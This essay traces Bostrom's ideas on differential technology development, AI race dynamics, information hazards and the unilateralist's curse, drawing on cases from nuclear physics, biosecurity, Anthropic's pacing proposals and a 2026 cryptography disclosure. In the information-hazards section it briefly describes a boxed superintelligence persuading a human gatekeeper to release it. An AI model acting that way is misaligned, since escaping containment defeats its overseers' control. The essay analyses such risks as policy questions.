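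Safety research can also speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on AI safety, showed how to train a system on people's judgements of which behaviour they preferred. The method later helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT. One could reasonably count it as alignment research, capabilities research or both. Nielsen and others argue that some alignment work has plausibly brought superintelligence closer.

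AI that does research may widen the gap further. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) includes the argument that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure. An automated researcher can try a thousand changes and keep those that raise a test score, but nobody has an equally good score for trustworthiness. Automating research may not speed up laws and institutions at all.

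### A race with a prize for carelessness

Even a developer who knows exactly which work is dangerous may not dare to slow down. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave this problem a mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice*, which FHI issued as a technical report in 2013. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these assumptions:

- Each team has a capability, drawn at random from a fixed range, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions).
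- Precautions cost speed. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. At a safety level of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%.
- A disaster is worth 0 to everybody and winning safely is worth 1. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus the teams' "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a team would be as unhappy to see a rival succeed as to see a disaster.

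Suppose two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, and one is 0.3 ahead. If the leader takes full precautions, the other team can win by cutting its safety to just under 0.7. The leader therefore has to cut too, which gives the other team reason to cut again. This ends when the leader's safety is down to 0.3 and the other team's is at zero. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. If enmity were 0.3 or lower, the same leader could take full precautions and still win.

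Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster, because the two strongest are likely to be closer in capability. The effect of information, shown in the table, is more surprising. The figures are the average chance of disaster at full enmity when the capability range is three times as wide as the safety range, so that skill matters more than recklessness.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
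|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 40% |
| Only its own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Every team's capability | 30% | 54% |

A team that doesn't know how its capabilities compare with its rivals' gains little on average from cutting precautions. A team that knows it is weaker has good reason to take that risk, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut precautions too. This counts against the hope that openness between AI companies will calm a race. But the teams in the model learn only about each other's capabilities. They cannot inspect each other's precautions or make enforceable agreements, and openness about precautions might instead encourage teams to keep them.

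The percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. In reality, some precautions barely slow development, several companies can succeed at once, and customers or regulators may punish carelessness. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled states instead of research teams and found less recklessness in some conditions. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

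Racing also takes time away from safety research, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains with a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The model compares the most capable AI that developers know how to handle safely with the most capable AI they can build. Development becomes unsafe when the second exceeds the first. A race speeds up gains in capability and pulls people away from work on handling AI safely. It also gives safety researchers less time to study systems at each level of capability before the next arrives.

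### Defensive acceleration and giving defenders a head start

The version of the principle best known among technologists came from outside Oxford. In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published the essay *My techno-optimism*. Some in Silicon Valley were then calling themselves "effective accelerationists" and demanding faster progress on nearly everything. Buterin proposed "d/acc", in which the d stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. He wanted people to build technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as better air filtration against disease, more secure software and tools for checking disputed claims.

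Bostrom's 2002 article recommends surveillance and allows for pre-emptive force against countries that refuse to regulate a deadly technology, whereas Buterin wanted defences that would protect people without giving anybody that much control. Buterin told effective altruists that d/acc was a rebranding of their idea of differential technology development. This is direct evidence that he knew the principle, although he credited it to the movement and not to Bostrom. Nielsen, who thanks Buterin for conversations on the subject, cites the 2002 article itself.

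The link is weaker for government money. Sandberg cites Safe Genes, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA to control and reverse gene editing, as an example of the approach, but this doesn't show that anyone at DARPA had the principle in mind. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA also ran the AI Cyber Challenge, which paid teams to build systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organizers and patched 43 of them. Both programmes fit the principle well, but soldiers and engineers were building defences against new weapons long before Bostrom wrote about it.

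*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement by experts, also contains the idea but not the term. Its priorities include faster repair of flaws in critical infrastructure and AI tools for computer security that favour defenders.

AI companies began to apply the same reasoning to their own models in 2026. In February OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which loosens restrictions on its models for security professionals who verify their identity. In April Anthropic held back the general release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it first gave the model to large technology companies and organizations that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had anything as capable.

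These programmes apply the principle in its narrowest form, because the same model can be used for attack and defence and the companies change only who gets it first. How much this helps depends on how fast defenders work. A three-month head start will do little for a hospital that takes six months to install an update. The companies also had a more direct precedent than Bostrom, because security researchers have been telling software makers about flaws before telling the public since at least the 1990s.

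### Anthropic slows down, a little

Most of these efforts speed up protection. Slowing a dangerous technology is harder, and few companies have tried to slow their own main product. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the industry should do so. He did not use Bostrom's term, but he asked for both halves of the principle. He had concluded that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies also had to slow the growth in capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

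The following November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a US law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He also announced steps Anthropic would take without waiting for a law.

Anthropic's main step was to delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and to improve its alignment, and he promised to extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough. More than 100 technical staff were moving to alignment, security and safeguards, according to Constantin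 (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after finishing any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models. Amodei called this an experiment. Progress can compound if each new model immediately helps to build its successor, and a waiting period delays each round. The law he has in mind would start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), attributed Anthropic's shorter wait to competition and pressure from investors. It also cited a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with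 AI's help.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these steps would gain. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland wrote that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic delays one training run while the rest of its research continues.

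A 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. In the group's model, this would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That assumes, generously, that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

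Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is measuring the six weeks Anthropic loses in that race, while Lifland is measuring the two or three days the world gains. A company that delays alone bears nearly all of the loss and gets little of the benefit, which is why Amodei wants a law.

The estimate also covers only the delay to the risky technology and leaves out faster progress on the protective one. In the worked example, bringing the vaccine forward by three years cut the exposure as much as delaying the virus by three years would have. If a hundred more people working on safety and security produce better safeguards by January, Anthropic will have narrowed the gap by more than three days. Nobody has estimated by how much, and doing so would be difficult because, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation*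 noted, progress in safety is hard to measure.

Critics disagree about whether the measures go far enough and whether they are real. Lifland would prefer an immediate pause in AI research and development while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

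The political communication scholar David Karpf had already objected in September, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei's moral concerns and his financial interests cannot be aligned. Karpf noted that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. Bank inspectors have an effect because the government can punish a bank, but voluntary monitors have no such power behind them.

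Amodei's answer is what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, *Racing to the Precipice* omits a benefit of precautions, which can attract staff and customers even as they slow a company down. But his evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring, and a rival gives up much less by adopting a popular safety practice than by delaying its next model.

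Amodei introduces his proposals by describing his history in AI and the commercial pressures he has seen, without mentioning Bostrom or differential technological development. He links to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper he co-wrote that cites *Superintelligence*, so he had probably met Bostrom's argument ten years earlier. But as a chief executive watching AI speed up his company's research, he could have reached the same policy without it.

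## Information hazards, or true information that can cause harm

Withholding knowledge that would help people misuse a technology can gain time for protection, as can slowing the technology itself. Bostrom (2011) set out a vocabulary for this problem in *Information Hazards*, which he drafted in 2009. He defined an information hazard as a risk "that arises from the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information" when that information could do harm or help somebody do it.

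Unlike lies and mistakes, information hazards involve true information, so the harm can't be addressed by correcting an error. A healthy bank can publish its accounts to rebut a false rumour that has started a run, but a weak bank can't do the same when the report is accurate.

Bostrom aimed only to catalogue these harms, not to estimate how common or serious they are or weigh them against the benefits of information. He wrote that the best response is often to do nothing. Calling a fact an information hazard in his sense is therefore not by itself a reason to suppress it.

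### How information does harm

Bostrom distinguishes six "modes", or ways harmful information can pass from one person to another. His examples include weapons, but a bakery with a famous cake can also be harmed through any of the six.

| Mode | What passes on the harm | At the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details | A rival gets hold of the recipe |
| Idea | A general insight, without the details | A rival hears that the cake contains no eggs and works out the rest |
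| Attention | A pointer to something already public | A newspaper mentions that the recipe is in an old cookbook |
| Template | An example to copy | A rival watches how the kitchen runs and imitates it |
| Signaling | A clue to a hidden quality of the sender | The owner halves the flour order, and suppliers guess that business is bad |
| Evocation | A vivid way of putting something | Customers who ignored a dry hygiene report read a gripping account of the same mouse |

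Secrecy rules usually protect data, but revealing an idea or drawing attention to it can do as much harm. The first atomic bomb proved to every government that such a bomb was possible, which is valuable to know before spending heavily to develop one. Attackers have countless possible methods to choose from, so a defender who publicly discusses the most harmful ones helps attackers find them faster. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

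He also sorts the hazards into six broad classes by their effects. One class is adversarial risks, such as an enemy learning where an army is. A person's own knowledge can also be a disadvantage. In a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a blindfolded driver has an edge because the opponent knows he can't swerve in time. Another class is risks to social organization and markets. For example, if customers learn from genetic tests whether they will fall ill, but insurers don't, those who expect to fall ill may buy more insurance and the others less, which can make the market collapse.

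Some harms depend on human error, as when a good score in a trivia quiz feeds a conceited person's overconfidence. Others occur when information spoils an experience. For example, Bostrom's father used to avoid the news so he could watch a recorded football match in suspense, but Bostrom's grandfather, who had seen it live, could never resist hinting at the result. The remaining classes are risks from information technology and risks from development, where progress in a field gives people dangerous capabilities, whether or not they have a particular enemy.

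Mode and effect are two ways to classify the same event. A stolen weapon blueprint, for example, is a data hazard by mode and an enemy hazard by effect.

Under information technology, Bostrom lists an "artificial intelligence hazard", in which the threat comes mainly from a program's cognitive sophistication rather than from any machinery it initially controls. A superintelligence that could only exchange text with human gatekeepers might still persuade one of them to let it out. This category fits the definition of an information hazard awkwardly, because the danger comes from what the system does rather than from somebody learning a fact. Bostrom partly concedes this in the text, where he doesn't count most such risks as information system hazards, although his table lists them there. AI fits better as a development hazard, since people can build a dangerous system only after enough research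 has accumulated.

### Physicists who tried to keep quiet

Scientists faced information hazards long before the term existed. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, and in 1936 he assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Bostrom cites him in a footnote as evidence that physicists could have foreseen the danger that early.

After German chemists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, Szilard asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to stop publishing on chain reactions. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused. That one refusal was enough to defeat the plan, an example of the unilateralist's curse. In April 1939 the group published evidence that fission releases enough neutrons to sustain a reaction. Within days, German physicists alerted their government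 to the military possibilities.

American physicists started withholding fission papers in 1940. Fermi withheld a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor, while German physicists relied on a misleading measurement of their own and chose heavy water, which was much scarcer. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the Germans. In 1942, however, a young Soviet physicist named Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading American and British specialists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. In Bostrom's terms, the physicists' secrecy reduced a data hazard but created a signaling hazard.

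### Biosecurity adopts the term

Bostrom's vocabulary has been most useful in biosecurity, the effort to prevent the deliberate misuse of biology. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) quotes his definition and cites his paper. Four of its five authors worked at FHI, so the citation shows the institute's own members applying its idea in another field rather than outsiders adopting it.

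*Biosecurity in an age of open science* argues that security rules written for dangerous materials fit information badly. It recounts a case involving materials, in which the United States realised in 2015 that it had sent out live anthrax instead of inactivated samples, in 575 shipments to eight countries. Officials can at least trace and destroy samples, but nobody can recall a genome once it has been published.

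Not all the cases Lewis and his co-authors examine support secrecy. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and critics feared that the paper would help somebody defeat the smallpox vaccine. Others thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough, which prompted work on drugs.

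Ten years later, two teams showed in the laboratory that bird flu could become contagious between mammals. A US government advisory board opposed publishing the papers as they stood, and months of public argument drew more attention to the research. Both papers appeared in 2012. Their defenders said that health officials needed to know which natural mutations to watch for. Lewis and his co-authors suggest treating nature as one of the "bad actors" here, since withholding the results hinders both terrorists and the people watching for a natural pandemic.

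The 2013 botulinum case is the clearest example of the harm too much caution can do. Researchers believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralize, and they withheld its genetic sequence until somebody developed a treatment. But few laboratories could work on a treatment without the sequence. When other scientists eventually examined the organism, their results indicated that the toxin was less distinct than reported and that existing antitoxins worked against it. Secrecy had protected the public, but it had also delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than it seemed.

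Lewis and colleagues conclude from these cases that people should disclose information in whatever way most favours defenders over attackers. This rule resembles differential technological development, but applies to facts. The best way to disclose depends on who the attackers are. If they are a few capable states, publishing something easy to discover does little harm, because those states probably know it or soon will. If they are many people with little skill, they may be unable to make even an easy discovery themselves, and publishing it could be dangerous.

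Later papers use the term as ordinary vocabulary. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises against demonstrating a flaw with real organisms, partly because a demonstration could compound the information hazards. *Governing biotechnology to provide safety and security* uses the term more loosely, to cover "research capacity" as well as knowledge, though a laboratory's capacity is not information in Bostrom's sense.

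Researchers put something like the Lewis rule into practice in 2025. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous requests. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, worked with four such companies to test whether the software would recognise harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned, and to develop patches where it did not. Other researchers needed the details to check the work, but anyone trying to evade the screening would need them too.

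The journal *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the paper's senior author, then arranged for a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), to hold the sensitive data and software. IBBIS decides how much to share with each person. In *When AI Meets Biology*, Microsoft thanks *Science* for accepting "our approach to handling information hazards", and the company believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed such tiered access. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment so the arrangement does not depend on annual funding.

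People at Microsoft may have used the phrase without having read Bostrom, and medical researchers had been controlling access to patients' genetic data in a similar way for years. The better evidence of a link is that Piers Millett, who co-wrote the 2018 paper at FHI, went on to lead IBBIS.

### A second meaning in AI

In AI the phrase took on a narrower meaning. In 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which lists 21 risks under six headings. They cite Bostrom's paper under the heading "information hazards". Unlike the biosecurity citation, this one comes from outside the institute, so it is better evidence that his paper had reached researchers elsewhere.

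But most of what the paper lists under "information hazards" concerns privacy. A language model might repeat a phone number from its training data, or correctly infer somebody's religion or sexual orientation from what they have written. It might also reveal sensitive material such as a trade secret. The paper puts help with cyberattacks or weapons, which a biosecurity specialist would think of first, under "malicious uses".

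The DeepMind list's use of the term fits Bostrom's definition, since a leaked diagnosis is true and can hurt the patient. Bostrom also discusses embarrassing disclosures and the danger that a future dictator could search the emails and queries held by a company like Google. But a reader who learned the term from the DeepMind list would know only a small part of his typology.

Some later researchers kept the label and its narrower sense. *Do-Not-Answer*, a 2023 collection of questions that a chatbot should refuse, has a section on information hazards that covers private data about individuals and sensitive data about organizations and governments. A model could score perfectly on that section and still explain how to make a weapon. In a new taxonomy that same year, DeepMind's researchers replaced their "information hazards" heading with "information and safety harms", which includes both privacy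 violations and the spread of dangerous information.

Other risk frameworks cover the same harms without calling them information hazards. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a 2024 database that adapted the DeepMind categories, puts leaked and inferred personal data under "privacy and security". The generative AI profile that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in July 2024 separates the term's two meanings, with one entry for data privacy and another for information or capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This separation probably helps officials assign the work, because a privacy lawyer and a weapons specialist need different evidence and would propose different remedies. Debates about whether to publish AI research, such as the one over OpenAI's staged release of its GPT-2 model, still concern information hazards in the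 older sense.

### The December 2026 cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at each company had independently found weaknesses in part of the cryptography that internet users rely on while testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so they existed long before AI found them. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which aims to withstand future quantum computers, were unaffected. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

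They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They also promised to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and urged others to hurry too.

Anthropic had been more open about earlier results. The difference seems to be whether anybody could use them against a system in service.

| Announcement | What the weaknesses affected | What Anthropic disclosed |
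|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a weakened version of the AES cipher, but no system in use | Both attacks |
| 30 November 2026 | The mathematics behind some post-quantum standards, with no practical attack | The full results, two weeks after sharing them with outside cryptographers |
| 5 December 2026, with OpenAI | Some cryptography now in use | That the weaknesses exist, and which standards are safe |

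In July, Anthropic noted that its attacks did not currently affect any production systems. Cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published an independent assessment of the November results the day they came out. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that, against the current standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already infeasible. Outsiders could confirm that the danger was remote, whereas in December they had only the companies' and the governments' word.

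Withholding the methods avoids a data hazard. It also limits the enemy hazard for everyone whose messages depend on the affected algorithms, because an attacker still has to find the weaknesses before exploiting them.

The idea hazard remains, because any rival laboratory now knows that the weaknesses exist, that AI can find them and that two teams have done so. The companies also narrowed the search by explaining that the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics, which implied that the weaknesses were in the older systems those standards are meant to replace. They could hardly have avoided this, because people need to know which systems to abandon. Within two days, people were looking at the likely target. By 7 December the New York Times had identified elliptic-curve cryptography, a widely used family of methods, as an area of concern, according to a timeline by the University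 of Michigan cryptographer Paul Grubbs.

Spies can also learn from the statement where to look. Bostrom calls this a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which possessing information makes somebody a target. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

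Some of the damage that week happened without an attacker. Bostrom treats money as a set of norms that work because people expect others to honour them, so true information that shakes those expectations can do harm by itself. After an urgent warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) on 2 December, Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) quote a US official reassuring the public that "people don't need to hoard food". False rumours caused some of this, including one that AI was about to solve P versus NP, the question of whether answers that are easy to check are also easy to find. Such rumours fall outside Bostrom's definition, but a vague true warning made them easier to believe. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, CyberScoop (2026) described an "information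 vacuum" that increasingly dire speculation had filled.

*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes how even the effort to prepare a calm response backfired. CIRG's new website, with its list of eminent cryptographers and promise of a statement, convinced people that something terrible had happened. Knodel concludes that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Waiting worked for the November results, which required no immediate action. It would have been a poor policy for weaknesses in systems that people were using, since nobody speeds up an expensive replacement without a reason.

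The December secrecy is easier to justify than the botulinum secrecy because defenders can act without the missing details. A laboratory could not easily develop an antitoxin without the toxin's sequence, but a bank can switch to post-quantum cryptography without knowing what is wrong with its present system. Without the details, though, a bank with a thousand systems cannot tell which to replace first, or whether messages that somebody recorded years ago are now at risk.

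The companies didn't mention Bostrom or use his term. They described their testing as best practice in cryptography, and private disclosure was already customary in computer security. The typology helps to explain their actions but probably didn't motivate them.

### Secrecy and its critics

Bostrom ended his paper with two possible responses and did not choose between them. Society could give up its unconditional admiration for knowledge and let outsiders help decide which research to promote, leave alone or impede. Or it could accept that some truths do harm and remain committed to free inquiry anyway, because trying to control inquiry is also dangerous. He thought that perhaps the best reason for the second, uncompromising position was itself an information hazard, because the norm of truthfulness may not survive if people make convenient exceptions to it.

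Secrecy prevents outsiders from finding mistakes, as the botulinum researchers learned. Defenders of secrecy can answer that results can be checked without being published. CIRG's members examined the November results before the public saw them, and IBBIS can give a qualified scientist the data that *Science* did not print. Both arrangements keep some independent checking, but somebody has to choose who gets access, and critics who are left out might have spotted the error.

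Secrecy can also conceal self-interest. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that people with access to secrets gain status and power from them, and so tend to think publication is dangerous. An AI company that announces a major discovery but withholds the details advertises its model while nobody can test the claim. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it protects American communications but also breaks other countries' codes, and a weakness kept secret could help it do the latter.

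The history of cryptography supports both sides. In 1974, IBM engineers designing the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for the US government, discovered a powerful new kind of attack. They made their cipher resist it and, after talks with the NSA, kept the attack secret. Academic researchers rediscovered it around 1990. For about fifteen years, the secrecy protected older ciphers from attackers who didn't know the method, but it also meant that other designers didn't know to defend against it. A Japanese team, for instance, published a cipher in 1987 that turned out to be badly vulnerable to the attack.

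In December 2026 the argument shifted from whether to publish discoveries to whether to make them. VandeHei reported that the Trump administration had asked the leading AI companies to pause their work on breaking encryption. The NSA disputed this (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer and co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, supports caution about disclosure but opposes slowing the research (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that people trust cryptography because it has survived attacks, and that a pause would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

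A hypothetical example shows when she is right. Suppose a bank needs 18 months to replace its encryption, and a hostile intelligence agency would need 30 months to find the weakness on its own.

- If an AI company finds the weakness now and warns the bank, the bank finishes a year before the agency gets there.
- If the agency steals the finding after six months, the bank is exposed for a year.
- If the company agrees not to look, nobody warns the bank. The agency finds the weakness in month 30, and the bank is exposed until somebody notices, plus another 18 months.

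In this example, research is better than a pause even if a spy steals the result. But suppose the bank was going to switch within 30 months anyway because of quantum computers. A pause would then leave it with no exposure, while research followed by theft would leave it exposed for a year. Whether research is better depends on how quickly people were already replacing the old systems, and on whether adversaries are more likely to discover the weakness themselves or to steal the research.

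Bostrom offers an argument for the pause. He suggests that a country far ahead in military technology may be unable to keep more than about one generation of weapons secret, so inventing the next generation early may only help its rivals catch up. The same could be true of an AI company far ahead in breaking codes. But Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in codes separately, and VandeHei reported that Google had told the government of similar though lesser progress. If several companies can find such weaknesses within months of each other, a capable state may not need to steal anything. Secrecy would then mainly delay criminals and other less capable attackers, as the reasoning of Lewis and his co-authors suggests.

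Controls on customers also restrict defenders, who use the same models. On 8 December Anthropic barred customers from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, calls the safety concerns legitimate but argues that broad restrictions would hinder the engineers who must identify vulnerable systems and design replacements. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that universities and start-ups cannot get, and fears that the NSA will gain the control over academic cryptography that it has sought at various times for half a century.

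Anthropic reasonably replies that publishing a paper is different from supplying a tireless assistant to anyone with an account. If a company withheld its own attack but sold the means to rediscover it, withholding the attack would do little to keep it secret. Anthropic expects the new safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus models, but admits that they may block some permitted work, including the design of new cryptography. The percentage is small because most customers never do cryptographic research, but the safeguards could affect a large share of the work of the few who do.

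## The unilateralist's curse, or why the most optimistic actor decides for everyone

Keeping a discovery secret requires everyone who knows about it to stay quiet, and Szilard's attempt failed when the Paris physicists published anyway. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explained why such restraint easily fails even among people who all want what is best for the world. When any one of them can act alone, the person who thinks most highly of the idea decides for everyone, and that person is the most likely to have overrated it.

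One of the historical examples in "The Unilateralist's Curse" is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two for hunting and reportedly said that a few "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland, and everyone else's restraint did nothing to prevent it.

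### One mistake is enough

In the model, N actors are each considering a step that would affect everybody. The step's true value is positive if it would do good overall and negative if it would do harm, but nobody knows this value. Each actor estimates it with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero.

Suppose each actor has a probability p of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, and the errors are independent. Then all N actors refrain with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, and at least one goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

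Suppose a step has a true value of −1, and an actor's estimate of that value has a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The actor will wrongly judge the step worthwhile only if the error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time.

| Actors who could take the step | Chance that somebody does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
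| 20 | 97% |

Nobody in this example is selfish or reckless, and their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. But the low estimates have no effect, because an actor who is too pessimistic does nothing, which is the right choice here. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, while its highest estimate, which determines whether anyone acts, tends to rise further above the truth.

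Auction theorists call a similar problem the winner's curse. If several companies bid for an oil field and each estimates how much oil it holds, the company with the highest estimate wins and has probably paid too much. Bidders want a bargain, though, while the actors in the model want to benefit everyone. Experienced bidders protect themselves by bidding less than their own estimate, based on what the field would be worth if every rival's estimate were lower than theirs.

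### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that somebody who could act alone for the common good should lower their willingness to do so by enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. They describe three ways to do this.

The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides, but only if they know who the others are. Sharing is self-defeating if the decision is whether to release dangerous information, because it can spread that information. People who have seen the same evidence may still disagree.

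An actor can instead correct for the curse on their own, as a careful bidder does, by asking what the step is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it. If true values are also spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best rule for four actors is to go ahead only when the estimate is above 1. A step worth −1 then happens about 9% of the time instead of 50%, and a step worth +1 still happens 94% of the time. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg doubt that many people can reason this way in practice.

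The third way is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, which "The Unilateralist's Curse" sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might follow existing laws and customs or hold a vote. If members cannot communicate, each can imagine how a vote would go and follow the result. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until they settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following year.

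Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, helps. The table compares several rules for five actors, using the same errors as before.

| Rule | A step worth −1 goes ahead | A step worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can act | 58% | Over 99% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Everyone shares estimates and acts on the average | 1% | 99% |
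| Anyone can block | Under 1% | 42% |

The last row shows the curse in reverse. When one objection is enough to stop a step, the most pessimistic actor decides for everyone, and five well-meaning people block a good idea more often than not. The paper's examples include the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a review board will censor too much if any one member can stop a publication. People who cite the curse only as a reason for caution therefore overlook its case against vetoes.

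The result of a vote also depends on who takes part. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people are unable to act because they long ago judged the action a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote among only those able to act leaves these people out and so favours action. A vote on releasing powerful AI models would have this flaw if only the companies that build them took part.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

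Real actors read the same reports and talk to the same experts, so their errors are rarely independent. Correlated errors weaken the curse, but they also make majority voting, its best remedy, less effective. If half the variance in each error is common to all five actors, the chance that somebody takes the harmful step falls from 58% to about 41%, but the chance that a majority votes for it rises from 3% to about 11%. If the errors are identical, both figures are 16%, because five actors who always make the same mistake are equivalent to one.

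The actors in the model are also naive, because they never ask why nobody else has acted. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, another LessWrong post, uses a result about juries to show what happens if they do. Fifteen scientists must each decide whether to write a paper that may be harmful, and each has a private impression that is right 75% of the time. If they all follow their impressions, a harmful paper appears 99% of the time. A rational scientist reasons that writing it only matters if the other fourteen have all stayed silent, which suggests that they saw a problem. But if everyone stays silent for this reason, their silence is no evidence about the paper. In equilibrium, each scientist with a favourable impression writes the paper only about 15% of the time. A harmful paper then appears about 43% of the time, and a good one goes unwritten about 18% of the time. A majority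 vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, so even rational people do better by talking to each other.

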